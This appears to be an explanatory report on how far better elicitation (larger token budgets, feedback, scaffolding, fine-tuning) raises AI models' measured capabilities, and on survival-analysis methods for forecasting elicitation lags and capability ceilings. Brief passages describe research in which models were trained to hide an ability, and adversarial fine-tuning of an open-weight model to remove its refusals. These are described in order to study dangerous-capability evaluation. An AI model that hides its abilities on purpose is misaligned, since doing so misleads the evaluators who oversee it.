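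*g* = (*y*(cap) − *y*(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2,

where *y* is the score at a given budget and "cap" is the largest budget in the test. The result is the number of points the model would gain from a tenfold increase if it kept up the pace of the last doubling. They called growth weak if *g* was below one point. All ten models were above that line on the capture-the-flag tasks, as were all six on TerminalBench. One point per tenfold increase is a low bar, though, equal to about 0.3 points per doubling. On The Last Ones, three of the five models were still improving. Sonnet 4.5 had flattened out at a low score and Anthropic's Mythos Preview at a high one, so a flat curve can mean that a model is stuck or that it has little left to do.

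An earlier post, UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, gives a better idea of how much the last tokens raise scores. In March 2026 UK AISI and the security company Irregular reported that models solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run at the higher limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, which even a poorly funded attacker could afford. The capture-the-flag results in the June study come from the same testing programme, so the two publications aren't independent evidence.

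### What the feedback does to the result

The table's averages include the half of the main runs that used oracle feedback, in which the model was told whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, extra tokens raised scores by 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 points without it. On FrontierMath, the gain was almost the same with or without feedback.

Even 8.3 points overstates the gain for a user who has no answer key. A run without feedback counted as a success if any of its answers was right, even if the model later replaced that answer with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse.

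With resubmission, scores rose between the first answer and the best one by 14.4 points on SWE-Bench Pro and 14.2 on HealthBench, the two benchmarks where a larger token budget alone added only 0.3 points. Splitting one HealthBench budget among ten separate attempts raised the success rate from 50% to 78%, as long as someone could pick out the best attempt, which a doctor might manage but a patient probably couldn't. These gains overlap with those from extra tokens, so adding the two together would count some of the improvement twice.

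All the cybersecurity runs had oracle feedback, so its effect on those scores can't be isolated, though a real attacker would usually get similar feedback from the target. The study is less useful for a risk model in which someone follows an AI's laboratory advice and learns weeks later whether it was right.

### Why newer models may have more to gain

A fixed token budget may understate newer models' capabilities more than older models', because longer tasks need more tokens. For each of several hundred software and cybersecurity tasks, UK AISI compared the fewest tokens used in a successful run with the time a skilled person would need. One-minute tasks took thousands of tokens, hour-long tasks took millions, and week-long tasks took billions. A token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which lowers the scores of newer models that could have finished them but not of older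 models that couldn't.

The FrontierMath results fit this account. Opus 4 and GPT-5, the two oldest models in the main experiment, stopped improving early, while most of the later models kept improving at larger budgets. UK AISI found a similar pattern on its capture-the-flag tasks when it measured time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For one recent model, the time horizon rose from about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours at 50 million. For the current frontier, it rose from about 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours, according to AISI.

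Something besides the token budget also limited the models. The number of tokens a task needs grows no faster than the task's length, so if tokens had been the only limit, a budget twenty times as large should have let the models complete tasks at least twenty times as long. The tasks they could complete were only six or seven times as long.

The token budget also changes the trend that forecasters extrapolate. For models released over the past year, UK AISI's frontier trend was about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

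In the same study, however, newer models gained less than older ones on all five main benchmarks from splitting a budget among ten separate attempts. On FrontierMath, three of the newest scored lower with the split budget than in one long run. Newer models also tended to gain less from resubmitting on Humanity's Last Exam and TerminalBench, because they got more tasks right the first time. The claim that newer models have more hidden capability therefore applies to long single runs, and for most of the benchmarks it is based on six models from two companies.

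### Better scaffolding and fine-tuning

METR tested whether better scaffolding raises scores and found little difference. People had objected that its simple scaffolds must understate what the models can do, given how much work Anthropic and OpenAI put into their own coding tools, Claude Code and Codex. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex with METR's existing measurements of the same models.

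He then resampled the results many times to see how often the company's tool came out ahead. Claude Code did so in 50.7% of the samples and Codex in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. He also raised Opus 4.5's token budget in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million, which barely changed the time horizon.

Both tools are designed for a human user to check in, which may have lowered their scores. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help to a user who wasn't there. The researcher thought some extra prompting might bring a moderate improvement. The comparison was also between two competent set-ups, so it doesn't show how much worse a poor one would do. But it is evidence against the idea that METR's scores for these models would have jumped with a better-known scaffold. It also conflicts with the cybersecurity results on the value of extra tokens, and UK AISI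 acknowledges that its finding may not hold for all software tasks.

Evaluators know much less about how far fine-tuning raises scores. In *The Elicitation Game*, researchers trained models to hide an ability and then tried to recover it. Prompting was enough on multiple-choice questions, but on a coding task, only fine-tuning worked on the models that hid the ability best. Because the researchers hid the ability deliberately, the experiment compares recovery methods but doesn't show how far scores would rise for models that weren't trained to hide anything.

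A former OpenAI employee argues in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* that companies mostly leave this gap unmeasured. He wanted them to train and test versions of each model specialized for dangerous tasks, such as designing a biological weapon. Only OpenAI had committed to this, and he couldn't tell from its public reports whether it had followed through. In the discussion of his essay, someone who had worked on early dangerous-capability tests recalled that in 2022 everyone had expected fine-tuning to become standard.

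Evaluators do re-test models after release, but the published results seldom isolate the effect of elicitation. METR re-tested older models in early 2026 with a new set of tasks, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) warns that these probably differ slightly in difficulty. UK AISI tested Mythos Preview twice. In the second test, it became the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks, but Anthropic had supplied a newer version of the weights by then. These changes make both cases unsuitable for estimating the elicitation gap.

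### How much is left to find

AI safety researchers call unused ability of this kind a capability overhang, and they disagree about how much of it current models have.

Those who think scores rise little argue that developers now use reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts, to teach models much of what scaffolding used to supply. When outside evaluators worked hard to improve their own scaffolds, they gained less than they would have by waiting six months for the developers' next round of training. People who use the models every day also describe failures that no prompt seems to fix, such as losing track of the logic in an unfamiliar codebase. One sceptic accepts that spending enormous sums on computation might reveal abilities six to twelve months early, but at a price few users would pay.

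Others expect a large overhang because companies move on to the next model before anyone has fully explored the last one. They expect people to keep finding new abilities in today's models, as happened with GPT-3. Sceptics ask for an example of a task that today's models fail but could do with a general method. Proponents reply that nobody could have listed today's methods three years ago, so the lack of an example now is weak evidence against an overhang.

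One testable version of the sceptics' question is whether the best model of a year ago could match today's best if someone elicited it as well as possible. McFadyen and colleagues partly answer this. With the same large token budgets and the same scaffold, the newer models usually still scored higher, so extra tokens alone did not make up for a generation of training. Better scaffolding or fine-tuning might have narrowed the difference, but METR's results give little reason to expect that from scaffolding on software tasks.

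People disagree partly because they are considering different tasks. Developers train hardest on work that a computer can check, especially programming, which also earns them money. They have put less effort into tasks such as running a small business or operating a graphical desktop, and some failures on these look preventable with better tools. One proposal is to assume that a model could do as well on messy tasks as it already does on comparable checkable ones, and to treat the difference as a rough upper estimate of how far its scores on the messy tasks could rise. However, nobody has a reliable way to judge which tasks are comparable.

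For a software test with good tools and millions of tokens, a forecaster can reasonably start from a small median gap. The median should be much larger for a cybersecurity score obtained with 2.5 million tokens. For tasks such as planning laboratory work, there is so little evidence that the distribution should be wide, with a substantial chance of either a small or a large gap. The final table shows which comparisons can support these choices.

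| Study | Held fixed | Task | Gain | Still growing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glazunov and Brand | GPT-4 Turbo | Buffer overflow | 0.02 to 0.71 on one attempt, 1.00 with ten | No, it reached the maximum |
| Glazunov and Brand | GPT-4 Turbo, error detector, twenty attempts | Crashing a program, shortcut removed | 0.32 to 0.55 | Not tested beyond twenty attempts |
| Davidson and colleagues | Varies; many comparisons use different models | Many benchmarks | Mostly equal to more than 5 times the training compute | Not measured |
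| *Humains-Junior* | Each of four models | Factual accuracy | −0.3 to +11.8 points | Not measured |
| McFadyen and colleagues | Each of six models, scaffold | FrontierMath | +11.7 points | Yes, for most newer models |
| McFadyen and colleagues | Same | Humanity's Last Exam | +11.9 points, or +8.3 without feedback | For one or two models |
| McFadyen and colleagues | Same | TerminalBench | +1.3 points | Yes, for all six |
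| McFadyen and colleagues | Same | SWE-Bench Pro | +0.3 points | Slightly, for some models |
| McFadyen and colleagues | Same | HealthBench | +0.3 points | No |
| AISI | One recent model | Capture-the-flag | 80% time horizon from about 40 minutes to 4 hours | Yes, success rates were rising for all ten models in the suite |
| METR | Opus 4.5 | Software tasks, Claude Code instead of METR's scaffold | No clear difference | No, a fourfold budget barely changed the result |
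| METR | GPT-5 | Software tasks, Codex instead of METR's scaffold | No clear difference | Not tested at a larger budget |

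## Estimating how long better results take to appear

A forecaster who expects a score to rise by ten points also needs to estimate when it will rise. If testers usually find the extra points within three months, the measured score will soon match what people can do with the model. If they take two years, newer models will probably have overtaken it by then. The methods medical researchers use to estimate how long patients survive after a diagnosis also work for estimating this delay, provided someone has recorded the failed attempts to raise scores as well as the successful ones.

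### What to record

Each entry in the record covers one model and one task that the model failed on its first test. The entry lists the exact version of the weights, the level that counts as success, the date of the first test, and the date of the first success or, if there has been none, the date of the last failed test. The record excludes tasks that the model passed on its first test, because they have no lag.

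The hypothetical model that crashed six of twenty programs gives fourteen such pairs. If the second team's ten passes included the original six, four pairs have a lag of six months, and the last failed test for the other ten was at six months.

A failed retest counts only if the testers tried something better than before, and testers put more effort into some models than others. According to *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its time-horizon study and did less for the rest. The other models could show longer lags for that reason alone, so the record should include a rough measure of the effort spent on each model.

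### Invention, application and publication

Before a better result appears, people must invent a technique, apply it to the model, and publish the outcome. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, by Lifland, Becker and Campos, lists dates that help separate these steps for HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. GPT-3.5 solved 48.1% of them in March 2023 without scaffolding. In October 2023 it solved 68.1% with Reflexion, a method in which the model reviews its failed attempts and tries again, and 86.9% with a newer method called LATS.

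The lags to 60% and 80% were therefore both about seven months, but for different reasons. Reflexion, the method that reached 60%, dates from March 2023, but someone still had to apply it to GPT-3.5 and publish the result. The 80% result depended on LATS, which did not come out until October. Both lags are approximate because the table lists "GPT-3.5" without a version, and the model's weights may have changed in between.

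The estimated lag also depends on which score is counted as the first. Four papers reported GPT-4's HumanEval score without scaffolding, as 67%, 80%, 82% and 87%. The 67% and 82% scores both date from March 2023, so starting from 67% gives a lag to 80% of less than a month, and most of that apparent gain might be due to differences in prompts or grading.

A forecaster who estimates the steps separately can leave publication out of the danger date and include it in the response date. The steps can also change at different speeds. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), researchers asked one model to build scaffolding for another, with a 2% sample of the test questions to practise on. If this becomes routine, the application step could shrink to days, and a forecast made now using lags from 2023 would overestimate the delay.

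The medians of the steps don't add up to the median of the whole lag. Suppose invention and application each take four months on average, independently, with the same chance of finishing in any month. Each step then has a median of 2.8 months, but the median of the total is 6.7 months, more than the 5.5 that adding the medians would give. A safer method is to simulate the lag by drawing a random value for each step and adding the draws.

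### Counting the pairs that haven't succeeded

In an illustrative record of ten pairs, six succeeded 2, 3, 5, 6, 9 and 14 months after their first test. The other four had still not succeeded at their last tests, at 4, 8, 12 and 12 months.

The median lag for the six successes is 5.5 months, which is too short because it leaves out the pairs that were taking longest. Treating the last failures as successes gives a median of 7 months. This is also too short, because those four observations are right-censored, meaning that the last failed test gives only a lower bound on the lag.

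A forecaster who collects only announcements that an old model can now do something new has a worse problem, because the failures never enter the data. Epidemiologists call this right truncation. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate of the average time from catching COVID-19 to showing symptoms in early 2020, which was 3.49 days before correction and 4.69 days after. It also cites work showing that in a fast-growing epidemic with long delays, ignoring truncation can make the average delay up to 50% too short. The number of AI models is also growing fast, so most are recent and have had time to show only short lags.

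The standard way to use the censored cases is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part I*, explain for cancer studies. It estimates *S*(*t*), the probability that a pair is still without a success *t* months after its first test. The curve starts at 1 and changes only when a success occurs:

*S*(*t*ⱼ) = *S*(*t*ⱼ₋₁) × (1 − *d*ⱼ/*n*ⱼ),

where *d*ⱼ is the number of successes at time *t*ⱼ and *n*ⱼ is the number of pairs still failing and still under test just before it. A censored pair counts in *n* until its last failed test and then drops out.

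| Month | Event | Pairs under test just before | Multiply by | *S* afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Success | 10 | 9/10 | 0.90 |
| 3 | Success | 9 | 8/9 | 0.80 |
| 4 | Last failed test | 8 | – | 0.80 |
| 5 | Success | 7 | 6/7 | 0.69 |
| 6 | Success | 6 | 5/6 | 0.57 |
| 8 | Last failed test | 5 | – | 0.57 |
| 9 | Success | 4 | 3/4 | 0.43 |
| 12 | Two last failed tests | 3 | – | 0.43 |
| 14 | Success | 1 | 0/1 | 0 |

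The median lag is 9 months, the first time at which *S* is at or below one half. Censored cases affect the estimate by reducing the number of pairs still under test. Only seven pairs were still under test at 5 months, so the success at that time removes a seventh of the remaining probability rather than an eighth.

The last row's estimate that every pair succeeds within 14 months rests on a single case. Only one pair was left by month 14, and when it succeeded, the formula multiplied the previous estimate by zero. As *Visualizing the quantile survival time difference curve* points out, the estimate reaches zero only if all the censored cases end before the last success. If testers had returned to one of the pairs last tested at 12 months and seen it fail again at month 15, the curve would have fallen to 0.21 at month 14 and stayed there. Clark and colleagues suggest cutting the plot off before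 the end of follow-up, where few cases remain. For this record, I would stop at 12 months and report a 57% chance of success by then, with no later estimate.

 ­

With only ten pairs, even the middle of the curve is uncertain. A standard 95% confidence interval for the share still failing at nine months runs from about 11% to 72%. As a rough check, the ten pairs were tested for a combined 75 months and produced six successes, or 0.08 per pair per month. If that rate were constant, the median lag would be 8.7 months, close to the Kaplan–Meier figure, but a third of pairs would still be failing at month 14.

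The method also assumes that a pair that drops out was as likely to succeed later as the pairs that stayed. If testers give up on hopeless models, the remaining pairs are the promising ones and the estimated lags come out too short. The lags come out too long if testers instead drop promising models because a newer one has arrived. The record limits the size of this error. By month 12, five of the ten pairs had succeeded and three were known to be still failing. Only the two pairs last tested at 4 and 8 months are in doubt, so the true share of successes by month 12 was between 50% and 70%.

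### Successes that fell between two tests

Suppose a model fails an evaluation in March and passes it in September. Someone with the right method might have succeeded in April, and this uncertainty matters most for the danger date. Statisticians call such a success interval-censored, because only the two dates around it are known.

Charniga and colleagues advise against placing the success halfway between the tests because this shortcut can bias the estimate. *Estimation of colorectal adenoma recurrence with dependent censoring* warns that the early part of the curve is especially vulnerable. Turnbull's method estimates the curve directly from the intervals, and *On Window Mean Survival Time With Interval‐Censored Data* compares it with such shortcuts.

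With a small record, a forecaster can calculate the curve twice, first using the recorded date of each success and then using the earliest possible date. If each of the six successes in the example followed a failed test two months earlier, using the earliest dates reduces the median from 9 months to 7. The forecast can then use the whole range from 7 to 9 months.

### Pairs that will never succeed

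Some models will never do some tasks, however long people try. A mixture cure model, named after patients whose disease never returns, allows for this by writing

*S*(*t*) = *π* + (1 − *π*) *S*ᵤ(*t*),

where *π* is the share that never succeeds and *S*ᵤ is the curve for the rest. If *π* is 0.3, the curve levels off at 0.3 instead of falling to zero.

Reading *π* off a flat stretch of the curve is risky. Putter and Andersen (2026), in *No cure for cure models*, simulated 5,000 cases that all eventually had the event, but in waves. When follow-up ended between the first and second waves, the curve levelled off, a fitted cure model put the share that would never have the event at about 55%, and formal tests indicated that follow-up had been long enough. With longer follow-up, the estimate fell to 25%, although the true share was zero.

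Better results from AI models may also come in waves, as new techniques arrive. Testers also look at old models less and less often, so a curve can flatten because nobody is checking. A forecaster should therefore treat *π* as a judgement and try several values, or forecast only as far ahead as the record reaches.

A retired model can be treated as censored, or its withdrawal can be counted as an outcome. Suppose the developer withdrew the two models last tested at 12 months, so that nobody can test them again. Kaplan–Meier censors them, which treats them as if they would have gone on to succeed at the same rate as the one that remained. If withdrawal counts as an outcome instead, 57% of pairs succeed by month 12, 29% are withdrawn, and the remaining 14% succeed at month 14. The chance of a demonstrated success by month 14 is then 71%, compared with 100% on the original curve. Counting withdrawal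 as an outcome suits a forecast of published results. Censoring is better for a model that someone has stolen or whose weights anyone can download, because people can keep testing it after it is withdrawn from sale.

### What nowcasting can and can't add

Epidemiologists face a similar delay when they count recent infections. Someone who fell ill yesterday may not appear in the statistics for a week, so the latest figures are too low and can seem to show a decline. Nowcasting corrects them upwards. Johnson, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data*, arrange past cases by date of illness and reporting delay, and calculate what share has usually been reported after each delay. If four cases have been reported so far and 40% usually are by this point, the estimate is 4/0.4, or ten cases. They then compare earlier nowcasts with the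 final counts to estimate the method's typical error.

The same correction works on a recent group of AI tests. Suppose testers recorded 30 failed pairs 5 months ago and 6 have since succeeded. On the Kaplan–Meier curve above, 31% of pairs succeed within 5 months and 57% within 12. Scaling up the 6 successes gives an estimate of 6 × 0.57/0.31, or about 11 of the 30 pairs succeeding by month 12.

But a forecaster, unlike an epidemiologist, knows how many pairs are still failing. On the same curve, 37.5% of the pairs still failing at month 5 succeed by month 12, so the remaining 24 pairs would add nine successes, for a total of 15. The two estimates differ because this group has had six successes so far, while the curve predicts about nine. The lower estimate applies if the group stays slow, and the higher one applies if its slow start was bad luck. With so few cases, a forecast should include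 both.

Nowcasting works for diseases because most cases eventually reach the statistics and reporting delays are fairly stable. Neither is true of AI tests. Testers move on when a new model comes out, so many successes the old model could have achieved are never recorded. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) found that submissions to one version of that programming benchmark slowed sharply while a newer version kept growing. Past nowcasts are also harder to check for AI, because an elicitation record might take years to settle, whereas German COVID-19 hospital figures took weeks or months.

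A single technique can also improve many models at once. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, had models write proofs, then repeatedly check them for errors and correct them. With this method, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5 each solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Their earlier scores were between 21% and 38%, even when each model could choose the best of 32 attempts. A record of how long better results took to appear would include three successes but only one invention date, because all three models used the same technique.

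Ignoring the correlation between pairs that share a technique makes the estimate look far more certain than it is. By the usual formula for an average, ten pairs whose outcomes have a correlation of 0.5 with one another carry about as much information as 1.8 independent pairs (10/(1 + 9 × 0.5)). Resampling whole groups of pairs that share a technique when calculating the uncertainty partly corrects this. In the forecast, a new technique should arrive on one calendar date in each simulated future and affect every model it suits.

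### The records that exist

Nobody appears to have published a distribution of elicitation lags for AI systems. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses Kaplan–Meier curves for AI agents, but on a different timescale. It measures how many steps an agent takes before it ends a task of at most 20 steps.

The most promising source of data is the SWE-bench leaderboard, which publishes every submission's result on each task. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) analysed 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified and found five combinations of model and scaffold that had been submitted more than once, on different dates. Within each combination, the number of solved tasks varied by 13 to 116. In the largest case, three submissions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the epam-ai-run scaffold solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 tasks, so at least 116 tasks failed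 in one submission and passed in another.

That still isn't a clean record of the lag. Only 46% of the submissions have a single usable model label, and the researchers had to standardise the labels by hand. Anthropic released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet under the same name, so part of the difference may come from new weights. Some dates are misleading too. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* notes an entry on the Verified board dated April 2024, before that version of the benchmark existed. Academic papers are little help because few give the date of their tests. *Frontier Lag* found a test date in only 18.4% of the papers it could access in full.

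### Working with almost no data

For most dangerous capabilities, a forecaster will have at most two or three relevant pairs. The simplest way to add information is to borrow it from similar tasks, as Johnson and colleagues do when a disease is too rare to have a reliable delay record. Suppose the forecaster has recorded one success in 10 months of testing, and a related set of tasks has three successes in 60 months. If the forecaster gives the borrowed evidence half weight, the total is 2.5 successes in 40 months. At a constant rate, the median lag is about 11 months, compared with 7 from the forecaster's own data alone and 14 from the related tasks alone. The half weight is a judgement, so the forecast should also show the result with other weights.

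The forecaster can ask experts for the rest, preferably starting with the chance that the model will never reach the level, and then asking for quantiles of the lag if it does. Suppose they give a 20% chance of never, a median of 8 months and a 90th percentile of 30 months. A lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail, fits those two quantiles with a standard deviation of 1.03 on the log scale. Since experts are often too confident, the forecaster might raise the standard deviation to 1.5 and keep the median the same.

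| Success within | Experts' distribution | Widened distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 14% | 21% |
| 12 months | 52% | 49% |
| 24 months | 69% | 61% |

Widening the estimate makes a very early success more likely and a success within two years less likely, so whether widening is cautious depends on the forecast's date.

The choice of distribution also matters, especially in the tails, so Charniga and colleagues recommend fitting several and reporting quantiles with their uncertainty. Lifland and colleagues estimated how fast post-training enhancements add to a model's performance, which required guessing how well different techniques combine. Defensible guesses gave growth of 0.6 to 1.6 factors of ten in compute-equivalent gain per year, so they published the whole range and asked readers not to take the central figure too seriously. Forecasters estimating a lag can be equally open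 about judgement by reporting how many successes the estimate rests on, how many of those came from other tasks, and how far the median moves when the experts' answers are left out.

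## Setting a ceiling that rises with time

The lag estimates give the time people take to reach a given capability level. To set a ceiling, a forecaster instead picks a date and estimates the best result anyone could get from the same weights by then. That estimate depends mostly on how large the elicitation gap will eventually become, which nobody can observe on the day of the first test.

### Why the ceiling needs a date

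A true maximum would have to cover every method anyone could ever try, including methods nobody has invented. It would also be hard to define, because enough extra training turns an old model into a new one. Lifland and colleagues set limits based on cost. They count a technique as a post-training enhancement if applying it costs at most 10% of what the original training cost and it makes the model at most 100 times as expensive to run. They call both limits very arbitrary, but a ceiling needs some limits, because someone who can spend 100 times as much on each task will usually get more out of the model.

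A quantile with a date avoids the problem of unlimited time, and people can check it. Suppose a forecaster gives a 95% chance that, in the next year, nobody will show a certain model completing tasks longer than 60 hours. When the year is over, anyone can see whether the ceiling held. If the forecaster sets many such ceilings, later results should exceed about one in twenty. Nobody can confirm a claimed maximum this way, because a better result can always come later.

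### A gap that levels off

A simple formula for the gap at age *a*, the number of months since the first test, is

*g*(*a*) = *G*(1 − exp(−*a*/*τ*)),

where *G* is the eventual gap and *τ* sets how fast people close it. The gap starts at zero, grows fastest at the beginning and never exceeds *G*. In every *τ* months, people find about 63% of whatever gain is left.

Time horizons grow by multiplication, so doublings are a convenient unit for *G*. If *G* is 2 doublings and *τ* is 6 months, the gap is 1.26 doublings at 6 months and 1.73 at 12. For a model that first tests at 4 hours, the ceiling is about 10 hours after six months and 13 hours after a year, and it approaches 16 hours over time.

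Nobody has shown that gaps close along this curve, and it would only roughly fit gains that arrive in waves. The formula is still useful because it has only two unknowns, and a forecaster can assign a probability distribution to each.

The band widens over time because *G* is uncertain. In this illustration, *G* has a lognormal distribution with a median of 2 doublings and a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale, which puts its 95th percentile at 4.6 doublings. *τ* is fixed at 6 months.

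| Months since first test | Median gap (doublings) | 95th percentile (doublings) | Ceiling for a model first measured at 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 hours |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 14 hours |
| 6 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 29 hours |
| 12 | 1.7 | 3.9 | 61 hours |
| 24 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 89 hours |

The median hardly moves after the first year, but the ceiling keeps rising because each doubling by then adds many hours. Uncertainty about *τ* has a smaller effect, which can raise or lower the ceiling depending on the date. If *τ* is equally likely to be 3 months or 12, the ceiling at 6 months is 3.3 doublings instead of 2.9, and the ceiling at 24 months is 4.3 instead of 4.5.

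The same distribution also implies how long gains take to appear, which the forecaster can compare with the record of retests. In this example, the chance that someone demonstrates a gain of three doublings is 4% within 6 months, 14% within 12 months, and 21% ever. If a third of comparable models had gained that much within a year, *G* would be too small or *τ* too long.

When a retest raises the floor, the gap *G* is still measured from the first score, so a team that finds one doubling at month 6 has used up part of *G*. If a forecaster instead adds two doublings to each new floor, the ceiling will rise whenever a retest raises the floor.

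### Extrapolating past enhancements

One way to choose *G* and *τ* is to add up the techniques people have already invented and extend the trend. Lifland and colleagues tried this for SaferAI, which was building quantitative risk assessments. The ceiling they wanted to forecast was how well a model will perform in later years if its developer publishes the weights, or if someone steals or leaks them, and people keep adding enhancements.

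They collected estimates of compute-equivalent gain, which expresses an improvement as a multiple of training compute, for 19 techniques published between May 2020 and October 2023. They adjusted each figure to a hypothetical average task because most techniques help with only some tasks. WebGPT, a model fine-tuned to answer questions using a web browser, had a gain of 20 for question answering but only 8 for the average task.

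They then had to decide how well the techniques combine. Within each of five groups, such as tools or scaffolding, they gave each addition an exponent from 0, for a technique that adds nothing to the others, to 1, for one whose gain multiplies in full. Toolformer had a gain of 7 and an exponent of 0.3, so it raised the total for tools from 9 to 9 × 7^0.3, or 16. To combine the groups, they sorted the totals from largest to smallest and calculated

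*C*₀ × *C*₁^*M* × *C*₂^(*M*²) × *C*₃^(*M*³) × *C*₄^(*M*⁴),

where *M* is what they called the composability constant. The final totals in their table are 169, 161, 45, 44 and 16. With *M* at 0.6, the value they chose, these combine to a gain of about 4.7 factors of ten. If the groups multiplied in full, the answer would be 8.9.

They set *M* by judgement and a few spot checks, and one of their results pointed to a higher value. On HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that require several steps, the scaffold LATS had an estimated gain of about 400 alone. Combined with another scaffold, ReAct, the estimated gain was about 1,800, slightly more than the product of their separate gains.

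With *M* at 0.6, the trend was one factor of ten a year, and varying *M* between 0.3 and 0.8 gives the range of 0.6 to 1.6. One step in their table doesn't follow from the method. A technique with an exponent of zero should leave its group's total at 30, but the next total is 134. Keeping the total at 30 would lower the final gain by almost 0.4 factors of ten.

Lifland and colleagues themselves gave several reasons to distrust the slope:

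- Newer techniques tend to use more computation per task, so part of the trend reflects higher spending.
- Many gains are missing because nobody has measured them or the search didn't find them. The authors guessed that this roughly cancels the effect of higher spending.
- The techniques came from work on different models, and researchers tend to explore the ones that suit the newest and largest.
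- A single model eventually runs out of room. They considered it practically impossible to enhance GPT-2 until it matched GPT-4 at competitive programming.

They also came to distrust the metric. A technique can have a huge compute-equivalent gain simply because extra training compute barely improves performance on the task, and if extra compute makes performance worse, the gain can be infinite. The comparison also becomes unclear when it spans several factors of ten in compute, because someone training a much larger model would change the method as well as the amount of hardware, and there is no obvious rule for which changes to allow. They recommended keeping the model fixed and measuring raw performance on tasks related to the danger.

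The trend is most useful for checking the early part of the ceiling's curve. When *a* is small, *g*(*a*) is close to (*G*/*τ*)*a*, so a slope constrains only the ratio of *G* to *τ*. A factor of ten a year is 3.3 doublings of training compute a year. An eventual gap of 3.3 doublings with a *τ* of 12 months fits that slope, and so does a gap of 6.6 doublings with a *τ* of 24 months. The two curves give gaps of 0.7 and 0.8 doublings after three months but 3.2 and 5.2 after three years, so data from the first months can't settle which is right. These gaps are in doublings of training compute, and the forecaster still has to convert them to doublings of time horizon.

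### Reading a boundary off many models

Thousands of people fine-tune published models, so their results show the best scores they have reached with a given amount of training compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses about 5,000 existing evaluations and more than 2,000 new ones to estimate the 0.98 conditional quantile for each of six benchmarks. This is the score that 98% of finished models with a given amount of pre-training compute do not exceed.

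Zhang and colleagues fitted a curve near the top of the scores, rather than through the middle as ordinary regression would. They used the pinball loss, which gives a penalty of 0.98*u* to a score *u* points above the curve and 0.02*u* to a score *u* points below it. Raising the curve slightly therefore reduces the penalty for each model above it by 0.98 times the rise, and increases the penalty for each model below it by 0.02 times the rise. These changes balance when 2% of the models are above the curve. The researchers also smoothed the corner where the two penalties meet, and restricted the curve to an S shape that never falls as compute grows.

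At 10²⁴ floating-point operations of pre-training, the curve stood at 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, 54% on MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, and 42% on the science questions of GPQA. The researchers tested whether the curve held over time by fitting it to models from one period and counting how many models from the next period stayed under it. On four of the six benchmarks, the share that stayed under was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. That is good for a curve fitted to such mixed data, but a share of 96% would mean that 4% of new models exceed the curve, twice as many as intended.

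On the mathematics benchmark, later models exceeded the earlier curve too often for it to count as stable, mainly at the high end of the compute range. In a separate fit, the boundary for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on the mathematics problems between the earliest and latest dates in the data. It also rose from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge that was among the four stable benchmarks. MMLU-Pro could be stable in the first fit and still rise in the second because the second holds a model's size fixed, and developers can train a small model with more compute.

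This boundary can be higher or lower than a particular model's ceiling. Two models can use the same amount of compute but learn from very different data, and fine-tuning may never close the gap between them, which would make the boundary too high for the worse model. The boundary can also be too low because the leaderboard tests every model in the same way, so the scores include gains from further training but not what better tools or a larger token budget could add. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a model family or training method that is rare in their data could do better than the curve suggests.

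Also, the 98% is a share of models, whereas a ceiling's percentage is the probability that the best result anyone gets from one model stays below it. Suppose people make 100 independent fine-tuned versions of a model, and their scores are distributed like those of the wider population. The chance that at least one exceeds the 0.98 quantile is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. A 95% ceiling on the best of the 100 would have to be near the 0.9995 quantile, far beyond what the data can estimate well.

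The comparison does help a forecaster judge which tasks leave room for a large gap. Models that had only been pre-trained were already near the boundary on tests of knowledge but far below it on mathematics and following instructions. That is a reason to give *G* a lower median for recalling facts than for reasoning, although the difference will be smaller for a model that has already been through a developer's full training.

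### Eliciting as hard as possible before release

A developer can also attack its own model before anyone else does. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download the weights and retrain the model to remove its refusals. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends that developers consider the whole range of versions other people might make, and treats adversarial fine-tuning as a necessary step before release.

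OpenAI ran the most thorough published study of this kind before it released gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) considered an attacker who had strong technical skills and millions of dollars to spend on computing but couldn't train such a model from scratch. They trained gpt-oss to stop refusing and then to do as well as possible on biology and cybersecurity tasks, using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods.

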